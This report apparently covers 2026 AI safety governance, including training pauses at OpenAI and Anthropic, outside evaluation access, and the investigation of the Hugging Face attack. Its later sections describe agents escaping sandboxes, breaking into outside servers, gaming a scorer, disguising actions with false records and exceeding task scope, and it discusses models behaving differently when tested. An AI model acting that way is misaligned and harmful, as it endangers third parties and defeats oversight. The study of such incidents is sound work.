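Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next flagship model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted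 the large training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

On 14 August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, after its agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI to a public letter that both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication.

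OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company later said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) instead dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected work first and the rest a few days later.

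Also in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline summary in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This was a step back from the original Astra, which OpenAI had four weeks earlier called its most aligned model to date, partly because it kept within its authorised scope more reliably than its predecessor.

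| What the company stopped | When | How long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July incident; disclosed 18 August | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | On hold by 18 August | Until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments | Unconfirmed |
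| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | From about 20 September, or 25 September by press accounts | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Open-ended | No release reported |

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The most useful figure it gave is for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false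 alarm.

The pauses were short, and a brief interruption to training costs a company little at first because customers keep paying for its existing models. Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter, when it announced its pause, than in the first half of the year. The loss would come later if the next model arrived late and customers had moved to a rival. The pauses therefore show that a company can stop training for a few weeks without its rivals' agreement, but they are weaker evidence that it could sustain the open-ended pause that Anthropic's earlier policy could have required.

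### Caution or protection of reputation

Every one of these decisions followed an incident or a worrying test result. We would expect this both from a company that cares about strangers and from one that cares only about itself. A public incident gives even a selfish company more reason to wait, because it can raise two numbers in the release example. The harm prevented by a repair rises because the company learns that its containment is weaker than it thought. The share of the damage the company would pay for if something went wrong again also rises, because customers, reporters and prosecutors are now watching.

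A company's motive for stopping is easier to identify when nobody outside has heard about a bad result, because the result then changes the company's estimate of the danger but does little to its reputation. If the company stops anyway, it is probably worried about the danger itself. The September pause may be close to such a case. If OpenAI did stop on 20 September, it did so five days before telling the public. But it might have expected the news to come out, since outside investigators were already examining its agents' behaviour.

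The decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra also rested largely on internal tests, which OpenAI could have interpreted generously but, to its credit, did not. Still, it made both decisions within three months of the Hugging Face attack, when another accident would have been unusually damaging. Customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so shelving such a model is partly ordinary quality control. Holding back a model that served customers well and endangered only other people would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's motives.

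The most informative records would cover the times when a company did not stop. Companies announce their pauses, but they have little reason to announce that a test went badly and training continued. If someone could see every serious warning over a year, what managers decided, how much money was at stake and what rivals were releasing that week, they could check whether the company stopped more readily when the danger was greater or when there was more publicity. It would also help to know whether OpenAI keeps paying for its extra monitoring after the public loses interest.

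OpenAI said in September that it would resume the training it had paused "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to the company's own judgement. It tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune, the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed these flaws before training resumed. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

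The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. If OpenAI had published its conditions for restarting and let an outsider confirm that it had met them, the public would have had a better reason to trust the decision than the company's word.

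### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Both companies have a body that is supposed to put their mission ahead of profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it sought to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversaw the change, told OpenAI that September that its charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

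OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

These powers are strong on paper, but the people who hold them are fairly close to the business. When the restructuring closed, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The Foundation also has a conflict of interest because it received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it has more to spend on charity when OpenAI does well.

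The nonprofit's board used its control once before the restructuring, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode shows that a legal power to dismiss managers is hard to use when employees and investors side with the managers. It does not show how the board would handle a dangerous model, because the board had not accused Altman of a specific safety failure.

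There is no documented case of the Foundation using its newer power to halt a release. It may have had a part in the 2026 decisions, but neither *Pacing model development* nor *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's two longest accounts of the summer's delays, mentions the Foundation or its safety committee.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Its trustees hold no Anthropic shares, which makes them more financially independent than the OpenAI Foundation. Under version 3.0 of the scaling policy, the trustees receive the Risk Reports and the safety roadmap, and the board must consult them before it changes the policy. They can also trigger an outside review if they judge that Anthropic has removed too much from the public version of a report on a highly capable model.

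The Trust normally learns of a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved it. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This check is well placed because competition makes that argument the most tempting one. However, it applies only if Anthropic acknowledges relying on the argument.

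The Trust has used its power to choose directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. There is no documented case of it blocking or delaying a release. The board had to consult the trustees about weakening the pause commitment but did not need their consent, and the policy does not record their views. Such a body can have influence without leaving a public trace, since managers may drop plans they expect it to reject, but outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening or the body never objects.

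### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. It was the first state suit over the attacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this made it a public nuisance under state law. He also accuses it of misleading the public by giving assurances of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. None of these allegations has been tested in court, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes.

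Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says the attack was one of at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents during testing. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint says some agents entered foreign government databases containing health information and others gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

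OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In remarks carried by Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour. He cited the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. He did not address the figure of 80 in those remarks.

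The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was and how many tests OpenAI ran. It also depends on how hard the company looked. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has notified more than 100 organisations, whereas a company that never checked its logs would have a lower count. If prosecutors treat a long list of disclosed incidents as proof of a bad culture, other developers may search less thoroughly. But Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

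Pusateri's point about other laboratories weakens the claim that OpenAI's own culture is at fault. If several companies with different managers made similar mistakes, shared pressures are a more likely cause. Those pressures would not excuse OpenAI if it knew its test environment was unsafe, as Bonta alleges but has not yet proved.

The best evidence would be internal messages showing who raised warnings and how managers responded. Bonta says that OpenAI has obstructed his inquiries and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the court can order the company to hand over more. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Developers would have much less reason to rush if they expected to lose whatever they gained from it.

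## Outside testing before a model is released

In 2026, most decisions to stop, repair or release a model were based on tests the developers ran themselves. Developers also let outside evaluators test some models before release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Because companies mostly allow this testing voluntarily, they can set the terms.

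### From invitation to publication

Developers typically choose who tests their models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, OpenAI described its choices for o3, a model it released in April 2025. METR measured how well o3 worked on its own, Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. American and British government institutes also tested it. Because evaluators specialize, a developer that chooses them also chooses what gets tested. A developer that would rather not know whether its chatbot makes lonely people dependent can leave out evaluators who study that.

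The developer also decides what outside evaluators do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), they may check the company's own tests, apply their own methods, or add expertise the company lacks. Evaluators who use their own methods are the most likely to find a danger the company overlooked.

Next, the developer gives the evaluator access to the model for a set period. The model normally runs on the developer's computers, so the developer may be able to record the evaluator's questions and later train a model to pass the same test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could ask it to keep no record, though this was not always technically possible.

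The developer then reviews the evaluator's draft and may correct mistakes and remove real secrets, but it can also call an embarrassing finding confidential. Finally, it decides whether to release the model.

Outside testers sometimes change what a developer does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might achieve. Outside experts reviewed this experiment over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its method in response. It also published which recommendations it followed and why it rejected the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American and British institutes found safety faults in other models, which the developers fixed before release. In these examples developers fixed problems, but OpenAI's account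 of its outside testing mentions no release that an evaluator's findings delayed.

### What evaluators can see

An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. That is enough to find out, for example, whether the model will write a working attack on a particular server when asked.

But a refusal does not show whether the model could have written the attack. Developers therefore give some evaluators a "helpful-only" version trained to answer any request, or they switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They may also show evaluators the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only text.

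With grey-box access, evaluators can see some of the model's internal workings or train it further on their own data. They might test whether a little extra training would bring back a dangerous ability that safety training had hidden. They may also see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which helps them measure rare answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has less than a one in ten chance of seeing it, but a product with millions of users would produce it often. An evaluator who knows which answer to look for can use the probabilities to work out how likely it is without all those tries.

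White-box access lets an evaluator examine all of a model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while answering). The evaluator could look in the activations for signs that the model has detected it is being tested, even if its written output never mentions this.

Some questions are about the company rather than the model. To find out whether managers followed their own release checklist, an evaluator needs documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that an outsider may judge one model correctly and still be wrong about the company's overall risk, because the company also has unreleased models, internal tools and versions customised for particular customers. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally, so a careful evaluation of ChatGPT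 would not have found the danger.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues argued that black-box access, which was usually all that evaluators got, was insufficient for rigorous audits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) repeats the main objections. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs can bias the result, and without knowing how a model works they may misunderstand why it gave an answer.

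Some evaluators now get more access. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's chain of thought. Those testing its hacking and biology skills also received versions with and without safeguards. But when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access, and many had only the product that any customer can use.

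The case for deeper access has also become stronger, because models now often recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3 that Apollo ran with OpenAI. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who relied on o3's behaviour when it was thinking about being tested would therefore have underestimated the danger. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning to discover this, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

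Reading a model's chain of thought can miss its awareness of being tested, because the model may not write that awareness down. Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness in the activations of its model Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, it found such awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Methods for reading activations are imperfect, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap is large, and an outsider with black-box access could not have examined the activations to find it.

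Apollo's main proposal is reasonable, even though Apollo makes its money from such evaluations and would benefit from deeper access. If a company's own evaluators used a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the company can show the outside evaluators don't need it. A company could hardly object that such access is technically impossible, since its own staff already have it. OpenAI took a step towards this in November 2026, when it promised four outside groups some of the internal resources its own researchers use, as ITPro reported.

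### Two scales for describing a test

"We gave outside experts access" can mean almost anything, so researchers proposed two scales in January 2026 to make such statements more exact.

Charnock and colleagues wanted to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice requires, so they set out three Access Levels that describe what an evaluator receives.

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, such as a list of the model's safeguards and brief assurances about the company's own test results. They suggest it for minor updates and models that pose little risk.
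- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, such as how the company ran its tests and how often its filters fail. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal test reports and some ability to search the training data. It might suit a model with a dramatic jump in ability, or one whose release depends on the evaluation.

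Miles Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now works at an institute that promotes AI auditing. Several of his many co-authors work for evaluators, so they have an interest in more auditing. But Brundage and his co-authors are frank about what each level would miss, as the table shows, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

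| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training records, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
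| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, any system or decision, internal safety messages | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus the hardware itself and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, AAL-2 needed a few more months of preparation, and the top two levels were not yet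 feasible.

Deep access does not guarantee high assurance. An evaluator could get full white-box access to one model and learn nothing about a more dangerous one that the company had not mentioned. Publications also draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues list the raw chain of thought under black-box access, but Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the three Access Levels, put it at AL2. Until publications agree on the levels, a company that claims to have met one should also list what it provided.

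### What the documented terms allow

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published self-reported answers from only three companies. xAI reported that it had not commissioned any independent testing for dangerous abilities before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it had, but added that it "intended" to share its model with organisations it would not name, which suggests that the testing was planned rather than completed.

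OpenAI gave more useful answers. The longest continuous access it gave any evaluator before release was between two and three weeks, so others may have had much less. Evaluators had a higher limit on questions than ordinary customers, and at most they could test a helpful-only model or one without safety training. None could fine-tune the model or see its activations.

Charnock and colleagues found in Anthropic's documentation that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had even less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a week. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed.

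Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the period before a model's release, but can freely publish what they find by testing it afterward. OpenAI shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it, though it has the final say over what appears in its system card.

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators, which few developers do. Evaluators must get written approval before publishing any research. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement and the outputs of "non-public models", defined as models and versions not yet available to the general public when the evaluator wants to publish.

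Under that definition, the most direct evidence of what a model can do without its safeguards may stay confidential even after the finished product is on sale, because evaluators often test early versions of a model and OpenAI does not release the helpful-only versions. One of the excerpts ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model may be obsolete. The excerpts come from different agreements, so they need not all apply to the same evaluator.

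OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved critical work, such as Apollo Research's report on scheming by OpenAI's o1. But readers cannot see what OpenAI has refused to approve, or what evaluators left out because they expected a refusal. Other developers seem to use similar terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by its reporters in 2026, that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

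OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

### What evaluators complained about in 2026

Evaluators' accounts are less precise than the written terms, but they describe what happens in practice. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said several testers often have to share one connection to the model, so they soon reach its usage limit and cannot run large tests.

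Axios did not name these testers or the companies they described, so outsiders can't check how common the problem is. The complaint about time is credible because it matches Anthropic's documented treatment of Sonnet 4.5. The complaint about usage limits could be true even if evaluators get higher limits than customers, as OpenAI says, because a higher limit can still be too low if several groups share it.

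Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He blamed this for the short tests and limited access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for their privileged access, even if nobody tells them so.

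Some outside tests would be expensive even if every developer cooperated fully. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluator EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require his company to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### Developers' reasons for limiting access

A frontier model's weights are files that a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards, so its developer has good reason to worry about who can access them. In a study for the British defence institute RUSI, with financial support from Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and sorted the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the test has ended.

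Evaluators can do much white-box work without a copy of the weights, by sending instructions to the developer's servers and getting back activations, or by working on the developer's premises. Some risk remains, because an evaluator who sees enough internal numbers may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and even word probabilities can reveal something about its size and design. Hurel and colleagues propose giving each evaluator only the access a particular test requires, for a limited time, and dividing responsibility for security between evaluator and developer. Their proposals are a good answer to a developer that refuses all deeper access on security grounds.

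More advanced protections are still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe trials by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute of a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Dangerous information needs different protection. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could ask it for help with a real cyberattack, and a detailed report on a biological test might teach someone to make a weapon. Developers can restrict such tests to organisations with strong security. They can also keep the dangerous details out of the public report while letting the evaluator publish its conclusion about how dangerous the model is.

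Trade secrets are harder to handle because a training method can be both valuable to a rival and relevant to safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Evaluators may also work for several developers and unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary". That seems sensible, but at present the developer usually decides what is necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose sending such disputes to an independent mediator so that the developer would not make the final decision.

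The Forum's own evidence supports giving evaluators fairly deep access to a model. The Forum reports that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves its harmful abilities accessible. An evaluator who wants to know how easily someone could recover those abilities needs to try recovering them, which may mean fine-tuning the model. Yet the Forum suggests that an ordinary version of the model, with existing documents, may be enough for evaluators who use their own methods, and that a version with less safety training "may potentially be helpful".

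Finally, outside tests take up staff time, because somebody has to set up access, answer questions and watch for leaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard agreements, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every term each time.

The direct cost is small for a large developer. An AAL-1 audit at the top of the price range costs $600,000, which is less than five minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Delay can cost far more. In the earlier release example, waiting a month cost the company $200 million, over 300 times as much as the audit. A developer in that position has little reason to refuse to pay evaluators but a strong reason to give them less time, which fits both the documented terms and the complaints.

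Outside tests need not delay a release if they start early enough. But a model may change substantially in the month before release, so early results may not apply to the version people use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for testing during training anyway, because a misaligned model could do harm before it is released. His argument is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators could do most of their work during training and then repeat the most important tests on the final version.

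### Researchers who test without an invitation

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and an uninvited researcher doesn't have to show the company a draft. But customers have to accept terms of service, which commonly forbid them to bypass safeguards, reverse-engineer the product or use it to produce harmful material. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, a researcher has to ask it, and the company's automated filters may be unable to distinguish the researcher from a poisoner.

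The company can then threaten to sue the researcher or close their account, which may end the study. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of such reprisals deters legitimate research. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, closed the film artist Reid Southen's account after he showed that the generator could produce near-copies of scenes from films. Midjourney may have had other reasons, but such a case gives other researchers cause to worry.

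A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for reporting faults, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. Researchers need both promises, because protection from lawsuits does not let them continue a study without an account. Many software companies already promise not to sue people who report security holes responsibly.

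Brundage and colleagues want developers and governments to create safe harbors that protect only people who follow established good practice and that leave no gap in liability. For example, a researcher who published a working recipe for a weapon should not escape responsibility by calling it a safety test.

Deciding who counts as a good-faith researcher is hard. A safe harbor is meant to stop a company from choosing its own evaluators, but if the company decides who qualifies, it can still exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers instead. Even then, researchers would have only black-box access to a finished product, and could report a fault only after the public had been exposed to it.

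## The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI never released the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agents had attacked another company. OpenAI let three people read some of those records. About five weeks after they published their findings, OpenAI dismissed their main technical contact at the company and two of his colleagues.

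### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. By the time OpenAI's own alarms went off on 19 July, agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events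 the next day and told the public on 21 July.

### The terms of the inquiry

METR had just called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the company's investigation, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed terms, which METR describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

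Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI first offered them two days in its offices, then invited them back twice. They spent six days there in all, the last on 16 August.

The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The other six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, but the agreement left out three more from METR's list: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

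The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI told them its own researchers had also lost access to that model.

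OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so METR paraphrased the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

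METR's policy is to take no payment for independent assessments, and it took none for this one. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, using about $400,000 in credits. The credits were useful to METR only for this work, so they are a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee. METR had more to lose if companies stopped giving it access. It acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

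### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. Within hours, most had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises without Hugging Face, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier judged that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications carefully.

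Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the others. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. The false records the investigators found were small and obvious, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. The investigators saw very little reasoning about deceiving people.

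That last finding is the least secure because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), far more than three people could read in six days. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code. METR says it could not rule out that Sol had lied. Using a competitor's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let it process confidential company records.

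The records were also incomplete. METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. That is plenty to establish that hundreds of agents cooperated, but rare behaviour, such as one agent successfully erasing evidence of its actions, could more easily have been missed.

### What the inquiry added to OpenAI's own account

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put OpenAI's report at 37 pages and METR's at 91. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

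| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did and why | Examined | Examined |
| How training contributed | Outside the agreement | Examined |
| Warning signs before July | Outside the agreement | Examined |
| Whether normal safeguards would have worked | Outside the agreement | Examined |
| The attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July | Outside the agreement | Examined |
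| Planned repairs | Outside the agreement | Described |

The inquiry gave the public a second analysis of the evidence about the agents, including a count of how many took part and a discussion of what the counts might miss. For everything else in the table, readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account, though OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the break-in.

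The missed warning signs matter most for judging OpenAI. The company found that in late May one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not realise the earlier events were significant, and the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated the missed signs as the main news in the company's report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but no independent investigator has confirmed who knew what, and the inquiry's terms did not allow METR to ask.

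OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also includes a finding more flattering to the company, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR thought one set of those safeguards, the filters against hacking, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

Two members of Congress sought more information. On 2 September, the Texas congressman Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. A week later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published questions about when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in the work with independent auditors. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that the committee was overseeing its review.

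Readers disagreed about whether the inquiry should be called independent. In LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Another argued that a company has editorial control if it can cut the text and decline to invite the investigators back, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that the report was much better than the company's version alone.

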